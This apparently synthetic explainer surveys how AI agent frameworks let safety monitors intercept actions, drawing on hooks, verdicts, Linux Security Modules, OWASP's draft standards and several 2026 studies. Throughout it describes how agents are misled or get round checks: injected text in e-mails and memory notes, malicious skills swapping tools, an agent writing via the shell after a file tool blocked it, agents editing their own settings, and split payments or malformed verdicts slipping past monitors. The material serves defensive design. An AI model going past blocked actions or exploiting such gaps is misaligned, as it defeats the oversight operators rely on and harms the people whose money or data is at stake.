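# What a standard mediation interface for AI agent frameworks should expose

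## Agents, hooks and the reference monitor

An AI agent combines a large language model, which chooses each step, with ordinary software called the agent framework, which carries it out. The model only produces text, and the framework turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an e-mail, querying a database or running a command. Because the model also reads text from strangers, a sentence hidden in a web page or message can steer those actions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

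Safety monitors are programs that inspect an agent's actions and can stop some of them. They often come from a different company or research group than the framework does, so they rely on the framework to show them each action before it runs. A mediation interface specifies where the framework must pause for a monitor, what information it passes to the monitor, which responses the monitor can return, and what the framework guarantees to do with them. Frameworks differ on all of this, and some give a monitor no way to block an action before it runs. Operating systems had a similar problem with security software more than twenty years ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

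### The agent loop

The running example is an invented online shop that uses an agent for customer service. A customer emails to complain that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, saves a note to its memory, runs a shell script, issues a refund, and delegates the claim against the courier to a second agent.

All six steps run through the same loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source agents and presents this loop as an algorithm. The framework waits for an event, here the e-mail. It fetches the session history and any relevant memory, and combines them with the agent's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools to build a system prompt. It then sends the model a list of messages that starts with the system prompt and the e-mail. The model's reply may contain a tool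 call, a structured request that the framework run a named function with certain arguments, such as "look up order 4471". The framework parses the request, runs the function, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the framework reaches its turn limit.

Looking up an order changes nothing, but writing the note does, because the framework will load it again later. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that, in all three, text the agent had written to a memory file came back in the model's input at the next session. If the customer's e-mail contained a malicious instruction and the agent copied it into the note, the framework will load that instruction again even when the e-mail is no longer in the model's input.

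The shell script looks like one tool call, but its argument is a string of commands that may open files, start programs or contact other machines, and the call doesn't list these as separate, labelled actions. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, criticizes earlier agent monitors for assuming that calls have known meanings and explicit targets. That assumption holds for "Refund 60 euros on order 4471" but not for a script. The refund is what the rest of the discussion will call an effect, a change outside the agent that the agent cannot undo on its own.

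When an agent delegates a task, it starts a second loop with its own list of messages and usually the same powers. In all 45 runs of the tests by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the permitted folder if and only if its parent could. The sub-agent's report then returns to the first agent as more text.

The model receives only text. The shop's instructions, the customer's complaint, the order record and the second agent's report sit in one input, and the model cannot reliably tell which of them has authority over it. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they examined. They conclude that a designer should treat the model as an operating system treats a user, who may have been deceived and whose requests need checking whatever the reason behind them.

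### Hooks, verdicts and policy

A hook is a point where a program pauses before or after an operation to call outside code. That code is the monitor, and the result it returns is a verdict. In agent frameworks, hooks attach to named events. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal-assistant framework, lists the start of a task, the moments before and after a tool call, a request for permission, the dispatch of a message, the end of the task, and an error.

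In the simple version in *Orchestral AI* (2026), code that runs before a tool call can approve, reject or modify it, and the first rejection is final. Code that runs afterwards can only change the output, for instance by shortening it. So a monitor at the shop could allow the refund, refuse it, or reduce it to the price of the lamp. *Kairos* (2026) argues for another verdict, hold. A monitor that can only release or refuse an effect has to decide as soon as the agent proposes it, often without knowing where the agent's information came from or what the agent's owner wanted, so it will err towards releasing too much or refusing too much. Holding the refund until more evidence arrives avoids this forced choice, provided the framework can keep a refund waiting.

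The monitor may also crash or take too long. The framework then either blocks the operation (fails closed) or lets it proceed (fails open). This behavior is as much a part of the interface as the hooks are. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) studied a system called Oathpost in which, by default, even a role set to enforce its rules would let a call proceed with an alert when no decision was available.

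Policy is the choice of what to forbid, such as refunds above the price of the order or e-mail to addresses outside the company. Mechanism determines where in the framework an action can be forbidden. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* likewise separates the specification of who may do what from the machinery that enforces it. A standard has to deal mainly with mechanism, because the shop can change its refund policy at any time but cannot add a hook to a framework that somebody else maintains.

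In one of Shaw's tests, the mechanism failed in a way that a more carefully written policy would not have prevented. The policy capped a search tool at 100 results, and the test call requested 10<sup>30</sup>. Oathpost, the system Shaw built, could intercept calls in four places. Three of them passed the request to the component that applies the policy, which denied it. These were a wrapper in the agent's own code, a network proxy, and a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol by which agents discover and call outside tools. The fourth, a coding agent's hook, could not convert such a large number into the required format and never checked the call against the policy. Depending on the configuration, the system either refused the call without recording a decision or returned no verdict and only added one to a counter. Shaw tested only Oathpost, so the result is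 weak evidence of how common such faults are.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such machinery comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report the US Air Force commissioned on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The report concentrates on a malicious user who is already legitimately on the system and can write programs for it, so controlling who can log in doesn't help. An agent with valid credentials and a model that strangers can steer presents a rather similar problem.

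Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a subject (a user or a running program) to use an object (a file, a device, another program) against a list of what that subject may do. The report sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamperproof, since otherwise an attacker can simply alter it.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other requirements itself.
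- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because without that nobody can know that the checks work.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program called the operating system, which worked on the program's behalf with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not solve the problem, because the mechanism would then run to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), states that the checks must cover the operating system as well as users' programs.

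Researchers now call the "always invoked" requirement complete mediation. It means that every security-sensitive operation must pass a check. For the shop, a hook on the refund tool is not enough if the shell script can contact the payment provider directly, or if the second agent has a refund tool with no hook. Li and colleagues observed this kind of bypass when they had Gemini CLI write a file outside its permitted folder. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

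The term "security-sensitive" is also hard to apply. It should mean an operation that some users or programs may perform and others may not, but such operations are hard to identify in a real program. Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012), in *Leveraging "Choice" to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, complained that the field had no formal definition "nor even a decent working definition". In 2003, developers proposed hooks for the X server, the program that manages windows on many Unix systems. They deployed them in 2007 and were still adding more afterwards. Agent designers will likewise disagree about whether operations such as saving a note are security-sensitive.

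Tamperproofing an agent's monitor means preventing the agent from changing the monitor's code, settings or records. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that all three, in their most permissive mode, could write to their own settings files, although the experiment did not establish that the programs then applied the new settings. Pirch and colleagues attribute the weakness to the design of many agents, in which the model's output, tools, memory and file checks all operate inside one application and the operating system enforces no boundary between them.

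Li and colleagues judge that instructions in the system prompt, such as "never refund more than the order price", fail all three of Anderson's requirements. The model may ignore them, injected text may override them, and they are not small enough to verify because their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough. Code outside the model does better. But if the monitor behind a hook is itself a language model, as in many current products, an interface can guarantee that the framework will consult and obey it, but not that its judgement is sound.

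### How Linux got its hooks

Around 2000, anyone who wanted stronger access control in Linux had to modify the kernel, the core of the operating system. Several groups maintained their own patches to do this, including RSBAC, Medusa, LIDS, SubDomain and SELinux, which came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Cowan (2001) pointed out in *Linux Security Module Interface* that few people benefited from this work because patches were awkward to distribute.

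In March 2001 the NSA presented SELinux to the kernel's developers. Linus Torvalds, who had the final say over what went into Linux, was willing to support such systems better but did not want to choose among them. *RE*, a later mailing-list post by a critic of the project (Walsh, 2003), reproduces his e-mails from that April. Torvalds saw no "one right way" among the security models and did not claim to understand the differences between them. He offered to accept a table of functions that the kernel would call at critical points, with each security system supplying its own. He also proposed attaching an opaque security identifier to processes, files and similar objects. The kernel would carry this identifier without interpreting it. "I want the indirection that gets *me* out of that picture," he wrote, and the market could settle which policy people used.

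Several of the rival projects then built this together as Linux Security Modules (LSM). *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, dates LSM's entry into the main kernel to December 2003. The framework supplies hooks and security fields but adds no protection by itself, and a module such as SELinux supplies the policy. Just before the kernel accesses an internal object, a hook calls the module to check whether the access is allowed. *Linux Security Module Framework*, by Wright, Cowan and colleagues, phrases this check as "Is this access ok with you?"

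*Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes how the kernel uses both kinds of hook when creating a directory. The kernel first runs its ordinary permission checks. It then calls a hook with the parent directory, the new name and the requested permissions, and if the module returns an error, the kernel doesn't create the directory. After a successful creation, it calls a second hook, which cannot change the outcome but lets the module label the new directory for future decisions. Most LSM hooks can only restrict access, and the kernel doesn't call them for requests that its own checks have already refused.

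The security fields deserve as much attention as the hooks. An equivalent for agents would be a label on each message, note or delegated task. The framework would carry the label along, and only the monitor would interpret it. The shop's monitor could label the customer's e-mail as outside text, find the same label on the note the agent derived from it, and take that into account when it checks the refund.

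### The same choice for agent frameworks

Agent monitors in 2026 are roughly where the Linux patches were in 2001. *GENESIS* (2026), which describes a system of agents for mobile-network research, found hooks the least portable part of its design because frameworks differ in the events they offer and in how an action is blocked. Claude Code alone has 29 events. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that a monitor may have to refuse a call by returning "false", raising an error, or not passing the call along. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that logs also vary, with LangChain recording tool calls, AutoGen keeping message histories and CrewAI tracking finished tasks, and that attacks can slip through where such frameworks meet.

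Monitor builders write adapters to support different frameworks. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) wraps the tool-calling code of three frameworks, and each further framework needs its own wrapper. *ClawSentry* (2026) translates the events of four coding agents into one format, arguing that a security gateway rebuilt for every framework is "not a gateway but a fork". An adapter can translate a hook but cannot supply one that the framework lacks, so the library in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* comes with a table of the places where enforcement is impossible.

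Agent frameworks could also adopt Torvalds's solution of neutral hooks and labels that any monitor can use. It will be harder to agree on, since Linux had one kernel and one person who could refuse everything else, while agents have many frameworks under many owners. The people who build monitors also disagree about where a monitor should attach. One view is that every framework should offer the same hooks inside the agent loop, where a monitor can see which tool the model requested and with what arguments. Another is that monitors belong at the effect boundary, the layer of system calls, network traffic and tool gateways that an agent's actions must pass through whatever its framework does. A third is that actions alone reveal too little, and that the interface should also give monitors the model's written reasoning and internal activity.

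## The case for standard hooks inside the agent framework

Suppose the online shop wants to stop any refund that exceeds the price of the damaged item. To apply this rule, a monitor must determine whether a call is a refund, which item the customer complained about and what that item cost. The agent framework has this information, because it received the e-mail, looked up the order and holds the description of the refund tool. On the network, the refund is an encrypted message to the payment provider, and a message for 600 euros looks much like one for 60.

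*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent with a limit of $100 per payment tries to charge $500. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, lets the charge through because the agent is allowed to contact the payment provider. A check inside the framework compares the amount with the limit and refuses the charge.

Standard hooks would also let a company write its monitor once and keep it when changing frameworks, because every framework would report the same events in the same format. Many products already have some kind of hook. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, lists Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, and argues that vendors adopted hooks because asking people to approve each action had failed. It cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its writer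 works at Zenity, which sells this kind of monitoring, so the newsletter's claim that the whole industry is converging on hooks deserves some caution.

### The hooks in OWASP's standard

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has drafted a common set of events called the Agent Observability Standard (AOS). Its overview page, *Agent Observability Standard*, is still marked as a work in progress, but its *Supported hooks* page describes most of the events in detail. At each event, the framework sends the monitor a message in JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling a function in another program. The monitor returns "allow", "deny" or "modify", and with "modify" it includes the changed content in the `modifiedRequest` field.

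| Event | When the framework calls the monitor | Main fields | Effect of "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An e-mail, schedule or other event has arrived, but the agent has not started | Type of trigger, content, event type and ID | The agent does not start |
| User message | Before the agent receives a person's prompt | Role ("user"), message ID, content | The agent does not start |
| Tool request | The inputs are known, but the tool has not run | Execution ID, tool ID, inputs | The tool does not run |
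| Tool result | The tool has finished, but the agent has not read the result | Execution ID, outputs, error flag | The agent cannot use the result |
| Memory retrieval | Before retrieved memory enters the model's input | Retrieved entries | The entries stay out |
| Memory storage | Before the write | Entries to save | Memory stays as it was |
| Knowledge retrieval | Before search results enter the model's input | Query, keywords, results | The results stay out |
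| Agent response | Before the reply goes to the user | Role ("agent"), content, citations | The reply does not go out |
| MCP message, outbound | Before it leaves for a remote tool server | The whole MCP message | The server never receives it |
| MCP message, inbound | Before the agent processes it | The whole MCP message | The agent ignores it |
| Delegation | When the agent hands a task to another agent | No separate payload | Not described |

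In OWASP's examples, every event except the MCP ones also includes a block of context with the agent's ID, name, version, provider and standing instructions, along with the time and identifiers for the session, turn and step. If a person started the exchange, the block also includes that person's ID, e-mail address and organization. Most events after the initial trigger or message have a `reasoning` field with the agent's stated reason for the step.

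The two memory events address the problem Li and colleagues observed with saved notes. The monitor can stop the shop's agent from saving a note that contains a malicious instruction. If the monitor fails to detect the instruction then, it can still keep the note out of the model's input the following week. A monitor that receives only tool requests might be unable to do either.

Other parts of the draft are less complete. OWASP lists six delegation events, such as handing over a task, cancelling it and asking about its status, but it relies on A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and doesn't define its own payloads for them. In the example tool request, the tool field holds only a random identifier. The tool's name, `send_sms`, appears only in the free text of the `reasoning` field, so a monitor needs a separate list matching identifiers to tools unless it relies on the agent's own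 words. The MCP example includes the tool's name but has no context block, so the message doesn't show which agent or session produced it.

The Agent Control Standard, a close relative of AOS, appeared in May 2026 and now belongs to OWASP's project on generative AI security, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. Its launch announcement says it adds hooks for when an agent moves from planning to execution and for when a sub-agent starts. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written for a company that helped found the standard, describes two further verdicts, "ask" and "defer". "Defer" sounds close to the "hold" verdict that *Kairos* argued for. The standard has a small mandatory core, and deployers choose which further layers to adopt.

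The Agent Control Standard defined how a monitor should refuse an action well before the project planned to build an agent that enforces the refusal. A July 2026 copy of the roadmap schedules an agent that supports the "deny" and "modify" verdicts for version 3, after the work on logging and on inventories of an agent's components. Version 3 is also supposed to extend MCP and A2A to support those verdicts.

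### One refund through the tool hooks

Suppose the customer's e-mail contains hidden text that persuades the model to refund 600 euros for a lamp that cost 60. With shortened identifiers, the framework's message to the monitor would look roughly like this in AOS:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "steps/toolCallRequest",
  "id": "msg-19",
  "params": {
    "toolCallRequest": {
      "executionId": "run-7",
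      "toolId": "refund-tool",
      "inputs": [
        { "name": "order", "value": "4471" },
        { "name": "amount_eur", "value": "600" }
      ]
    },
    "reasoning": "The lamp arrived broken and the customer is owed 600 euros.",
    "context": {
      "agent": {
        "id": "shop-agent",
        "instructions": "Never refund more than the item's price."
      },
      "session": { "id": "session-88" },
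      "turnId": "turn-1",
      "stepId": "step-5",
      "timestamp": "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The monitor could deny the call or cut the amount to the price of the lamp. In the second case it would answer:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "msg-19",
  "result": {
    "decision": "modify",
    "modifiedRequest": {
      "inputs": [
        { "name": "order", "value": "4471" },
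        { "name": "amount_eur", "value": "60" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The framework then runs the refund tool with the new amount. When the tool finishes, the framework sends a tool-result message with the same execution ID, and the monitor can check that the payment provider reported 60 euros.

The request contains neither the customer's e-mail nor the price of the lamp. The monitor received the e-mail with the trigger event and the price with the result of the order lookup, and it must have stored both and linked them through the session ID. A monitor attached only to the tool-request event would have the shop's rule, because the agent's instructions are in the context block, but would have to get the price some other way. The framework may have the whole history, but AOS sends it in pieces, and each monitor has to reassemble it.

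Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, a separate project with a confusingly similar name, uses the opposite design. The framework sends a complete JSON snapshot at every point where it needs a decision, and the component that applies the policy keeps no state between calls. This makes monitors simpler, but the framework has to include everything they might need in each message.

### Microsoft's adapters for ten frameworks

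AOS depends on framework developers adopting its events, while Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works with the hooks that frameworks already have. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft specification, covers ten frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and requires an adapter for each that translates the framework's own hooks into a common form.

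That form is much smaller than AOS. A request contains the tool's name, its arguments, IDs for the call and the agent, and a field for any other data the framework supplies. The answer allows or blocks the call and can include a reason, changed arguments and an audit log record. The adapter also counts calls and tokens during a session, so a rule such as "at most ten tool calls" is easy to apply. The form has no standard field for the user's request or earlier messages, and the shop's rule about the lamp's price would need extra data.

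Some of the contract's guarantees go further than OWASP's hook descriptions. If the component that evaluates the policy raises an error, the adapter must deny the call. Each session uses its own copy of the policy, made when the session starts, so nobody can loosen the rules partway through. An optional check compares a fingerprint of the tool's source code with the one recorded when the developer registered the tool. This stops someone from putting different code behind a trusted name, which a monitor that only reads tool names would miss.

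The adapters are only as good as the hooks beneath them, though, and these differ a lot:

- In LangChain, the adapter wraps both tool calls and model calls. It can check the arguments of a refund before the tool runs.
- In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the callback before a tool call checks only the tool's name. It can forbid refunds altogether but can't cap them. For that, the developer has to wrap the refund function in a separate guard.
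- In AutoGen, the adapter recognizes tool calls by their message type. If that type isn't available in the installed software, the adapter skips the tool checks and only scans the text of messages.
- In smolagents, the recommended callback runs after each step, when the refund has already gone out.

The older smolagents integration wrapped each tool and could check a call before it ran. Oddly, Microsoft now discourages that method in favor of the framework's own callback, which runs too late to do this. The contract specifies interception of memory writes only for LangChain, and only through an older technique that replaces the framework's functions while the program runs.

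This is probably the best evidence for a standard that frameworks themselves adopt. Microsoft had the resources to write ten adapters and a common contract, but the same refund policy still can't work the same way across all ten.

### Hooks in current products

The products that companies use today differ just as much. The table lists the main hooks for controlling actions in four of them: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Docker's agent; and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. The Cursor entry is based on Uchibeke, who attached a monitor to the editor. The other entries are based on the November 2026 versions of Anthropic's documentation, Docker's *Hooks* and Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*.

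| Product and event | Can it block? | When it does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `PreToolUse` | Yes | `EndConversation` calls; calls outside the hook's filter |
| Claude Code, `PostToolUse` | No, the tool has already run | `EndConversation` calls; calls outside the hook's filter |
| Cursor, `beforeShellExecution` | Yes | Actions other than shell commands, judging by its name |
| Docker, `pre_tool_use` (default setting) | Yes | Calls that the agent approves automatically; calls for which a rule requires the user's approval |
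| Docker, `tool_guard` | Yes | Calls outside the hook's filter; all calls in the experimental WebAssembly version |
| Docker, `user_prompt_submit` | Yes | Delegated tasks; follow-up messages waiting in a queue |
| Azure SRE Agent, `Start` | No | Conversations from sources the hook excludes; child agents, unless the hook is their own |
| Azure SRE Agent, `PreToolUse` | Yes | If the hook has no filter; after an earlier hook denies the call or asks the user; in child agents, if the hook belongs only to the parent |
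| Azure SRE Agent, `PostToolUse` | It can withhold the result | Same as `PreToolUse` |
| Azure SRE Agent, `Stop` | It can send the agent back to work | Child agents, unless the hook is their own |

Docker's `pre_tool_use` hook has a misleading name. By default it helps decide whether to approve a call, so it runs only when the agent's safety mode would otherwise ask for approval. If the shop has configured the agent to approve refunds automatically, a monitor on this hook never receives those calls. Yet Docker describes the matching command-line option as running a command before every tool call. An extra setting makes the hook run regardless of approvals, and Docker has since added `tool_guard`, which checks every call before approval and blocks it if the check crashes. Docker also moved its own filter for passwords and other secrets to an earlier event so that it covers automatically approved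 calls. Filters that users attached to `pre_tool_use` still miss those calls unless users move them too.

Claude Code, by contrast, runs `PreToolUse` hooks before it checks its permission mode, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, so a hook can deny a call even when the user has turned permission checks off. A hook's filter can still miss calls. Claude Code can start shell commands through two tools, Bash and Monitor, and a hook that filters for Bash has covered both only since version 2.1.314. Anthropic describes the finer filter on command patterns as best-effort and advises against relying on it for hard rules.

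Even "allow" means different things in different products. In Claude Code, as Crosley explains, a hook's "allow" cannot override a rule that forbids the call. In Docker's `tool_guard`, it is only advice, and the normal permission rules still apply. In the Azure agent, an explicit "allow" from a user's script skips the product's access policy, including a rule that forbids the tool everywhere. A monitor that returns "allow" to mean "no objection" would be harmless in the first two products but could bypass a safeguard in the third. Other frameworks have additional verdicts. Strands Agents has "guide", which cancels the operation and gives the model feedback for another attempt, and Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* describes "skip", which replaces the step with a result the hook supplies.

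The three documented products share one small convention, which is to block a tool call when a pre-call hook script exits with code 2. Exit code 1, the usual sign that a program has failed, blocks the call in Docker but lets it proceed by default in Claude Code and the Azure agent, though both have a setting to block it. The Azure agent also accepts hooks in which a language model makes the decision, and the model must answer in a field called `ok`. If it returns `{"decision": "block"}`, which works for scripts, the agent treats the answer as malformed and allows the action.

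Delegation matters for the shop because a second agent handles the claim against the courier. In Claude Code, hooks from the user's settings also run inside sub-agents, and each message identifies the sub-agent. In the Azure agent, a hook on the parent can stop the parent from launching a child but doesn't run inside the child's loop. There, a refund cap on the shop's first agent would not apply to a refund by the second. An administrator would have to attach the cap to the second agent as well, or set it for the whole installation.

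The products also differ in how much of the framework's information they share with hooks. The Azure agent comes closest to the ideal. Before a tool call, it sends the hook details of what the tool does, whether it changes anything and whether it needs approval, along with a file containing the conversation transcript. However, if several hooks run on the same event, only the first gets the transcript. Docker sends the tool's category and the current safety policy to `tool_guard`, but not the conversation.

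### Two tests of checks before tool calls

Two groups have measured how well a check before each tool call works. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) modify the software libraries that programs use to communicate with a model, rather than using framework hooks. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server and pauses the agent until the server responds. This works with 14 libraries and frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go, and the developer adds only a couple of lines of code.

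The server collects every piece of text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known attacks and then applies the operator's own rules. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 48 attacks, such as database commands that delete a table and attempts to read password files, which they compiled from OWASP guidance and earlier research. The system blocked all 48, but it also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition. The median delay on a local installation was 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond.

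The delay and false-alarm results are useful evidence that such checks are practical, but the perfect score on the 48 attacks is weaker evidence. Even with a random sample of 48 attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. These attacks were not a random sample, because the researchers who built the detector also chose them, and they acknowledge that it may miss new variants. An inflated refund would also contain no suspicious text, so the shop would have to write a rule about refunds to catch it.

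Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, uses rules of this kind. Each agent has a digitally signed "passport" that lists what it may do and within what limits. When the framework's hook reports a tool call, the system checks that the passport is active and covers the action, then applies the rules for that type of action. The rules for refunds require an amount, a currency and a reason code, and deny the call if the amount is over the limit or the currency or reason isn't on the approved list. The decision doesn't involve a language model. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on a cloud server, not counting the time to reach the server.

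To test the system, Uchibeke's company ran a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost anything, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In 202 attempts the model never requested the transfer. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

On the hardest level, the policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would deny every transfer, fraudulent or not. The contest usefully shows that people who had persuaded the model could not get past the policy check. It doesn't show that a policy loose enough for a working bank or shop would stop most fraud, because the hardest level included no legitimate transfers to let through. Uchibeke also notes that the system checks each call separately, so an attacker could split one large payment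 into several small ones. Participants chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

Neither test measured coverage, meaning the share of an agent's consequential actions that reach the check. Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass the modified library, and Uchibeke assumes that the framework calls the hook every time. Both results therefore apply only to calls that reach the check. They also concern only tool calls, so the case for the memory, retrieval and delegation events in AOS is still supported only by argument.

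The shop's shell script shows why coverage matters. If the agent writes the script in one step and runs it in another, the hook before the second call might receive only the file's name. If the script then issued a refund, no hook in the agent loop would run.

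## The case for mediation at the operating system, network and tool gateway

When the shop's script issues a refund without using the refund tool, it must still go through the operating system to connect to the payment provider and send the request, as the refund tool would. A monitor at that point can stop the refund whether or not the agent declared it.

*Kairos* argues that complete mediation at the tool interface is only an assumption about how the agent is set up, whereas at the effect boundary the mechanism itself can provide it. The boundary also stays the same when the framework changes, so a monitor there needs no adapters like Microsoft's. It can work with a closed-source product and doesn't need refitting after every update.

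The agent itself may also turn hostile. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) assumes that an agent exposed to unfiltered text from the internet will eventually become malicious, and that it can mount sophisticated attacks on whatever confines it. A check inside the agent's own program is a weak defense against such an agent, so *ClawLess* puts its check in a separate layer underneath. The paper describes the design but does not measure how well it works.

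### The narrow interface that agents lack

Operating systems can check so much in one place because ordinary programs have few ways to reach files or the network. They have to make a system call, a request to the kernel in a fixed format. Pirch and colleagues give the example of `read`, which handles almost every attempt to read stored data on Unix-like systems. The main exception is memory mapping.

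One argument for mediation outside the agent framework is that skills (packages of instructions, sometimes with their own programs, that extend an agent) have no single way to access a resource. One skill may read a file with `cat`, another with `grep`, and a third with its own program. A malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool, for instance by changing the `PATH` setting that tells the shell where to look for programs. The framework would then report a call to the trusted tool even though different code ran.

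Pirch and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on four open-source agents. In the first, the agent read a file containing a command and ran the command. In the second, the agent downloaded a skill with a bundled program and ran the program. Both attacks worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The first failed on IronClaw, and the second did not apply to it. The choice of model also mattered. When the researchers repeated the tests on OpenClaw with three other models, the first attack failed every time and the second worked with only one of them, although they did not tailor the attacks to the new models.

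They recommend building the missing interface. It would include tools that skills cannot replace and narrow, checked routes for file writes, network access, shell commands and credentials. The designs below instead use interfaces that already exist underneath or around the agent.

### Kairos: holding effects at the boundary

Kairos runs the whole agent, including its tools and any scripts it writes, inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can affect the outside world only through its working folder, the network, and the terminal where the user enters the task. The monitor runs outside the virtual machine and handles these effects.

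1. The agent tries to write a file or send a request.
2. The monitor applies the operator's policy. It refuses the effect if a rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data. Otherwise it defers the decision.
3. A deferred file write goes into a copy of the folder that only the agent can see. A deferred request that would change something elsewhere waits at a network proxy, and the agent receives a stand-in reply and carries on. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page, the decision can't wait.
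4. The monitor also holds the effects that follow, since they may depend on the deferred one.
5. Before any of them becomes irreversible, a second language model or a person decides. This judge receives the task, the record of events and the origin of each value. Refused effects disappear, and the monitor tells the agent so.

Suppose the shop's policy trusts the order database and treats the amount as a value that steers a refund. A refund of 60 euros matches the price in the order record and goes out. A refund of 600 matches only the customer's e-mail, so Kairos holds it. If the agent then tries to e-mail the customer that the money is on its way, the prototype has to settle the refund first, because it can keep only one set of held effects open. The matching is literal, so a refund of "60.00" would not match "60" and would also go to the judge.

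The threat model has two levels. At the first, even if the agent is entirely hostile, no effect should leave without passing the monitor, become irreversible before release, or appear outside after a refusal. This assumes that the virtual machine has no other exits and that the host is sound. Kairos also lets through all traffic to the model's provider, so a tool that the provider ran on its own servers would act outside the boundary. At the second level, which concerns whether the monitor releases the right effects, *Kairos* assumes that the agent follows injected instructions but doesn't deliberately disguise values, for instance by encoding a password before sending it.

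The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks and 629 prompt injections. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the defense reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with the defense and 82.7% without it, but each setup was run only once, so this difference is not meaningful. A strict version that refused everything it could not confirm as safe under the policy was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of tasks.

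Two other benchmarks were harder. On open-ended tasks, the attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1% because later steps depended on effects that Kairos was holding. Against an attacker who rewrote the injections to get past the defense, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. The second model increased token use by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack.

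These results support holding effects more than they support doing it at the operating system. The benchmarks' tools are simulated and never touch a real file or network, so an adapter turned each named tool call into an event for the monitor. This gave the monitor roughly the information that a framework hook would provide. The delay figures come from the real operating system boundary, but the security and task-completion figures come from the simulated tools.

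### AgentBouncer: judging system calls against the task

Joos and Pradel (2026) tested their monitor, AgentBouncer, on real system calls. When a tool tries to open a file, start a program or stop another process, the Linux kernel pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which reduces it to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write. A proxy decrypts web requests and puts them in the same form.

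AgentBouncer first checks for an earlier decision on the same request, then compares the request with a list of 60 harmless patterns, such as running standard system programs, and then with earlier approvals that cover a whole folder. It calls a language model, the arbiter, only if none of these applies. The arbiter assesses whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The less necessary the request seems, the higher the arbiter's confidence in its safety must be. A denied call fails with an ordinary permission error, which many tools can handle without stopping.

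The design treats more as trusted than Kairos does: the user, the agent framework, the kernel, the installed system tools and the model provider. It treats added tools, existing scripts and the code the agent works on as untrusted. Joos and Pradel tried 340 attacks, pursuing each of 85 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting system files, by four routes: an instruction added to the task, a tool that secretly did more than its description said, a planted script, and a repository whose tests set off the attack. During the attacks, the agent was working on real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

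| Defense | What it checks | Success of malicious tools | Success of all attacks | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 89.4% | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt | 100% | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call, with a classifier | 12.9% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 100% | 83.5% | 67.1% |
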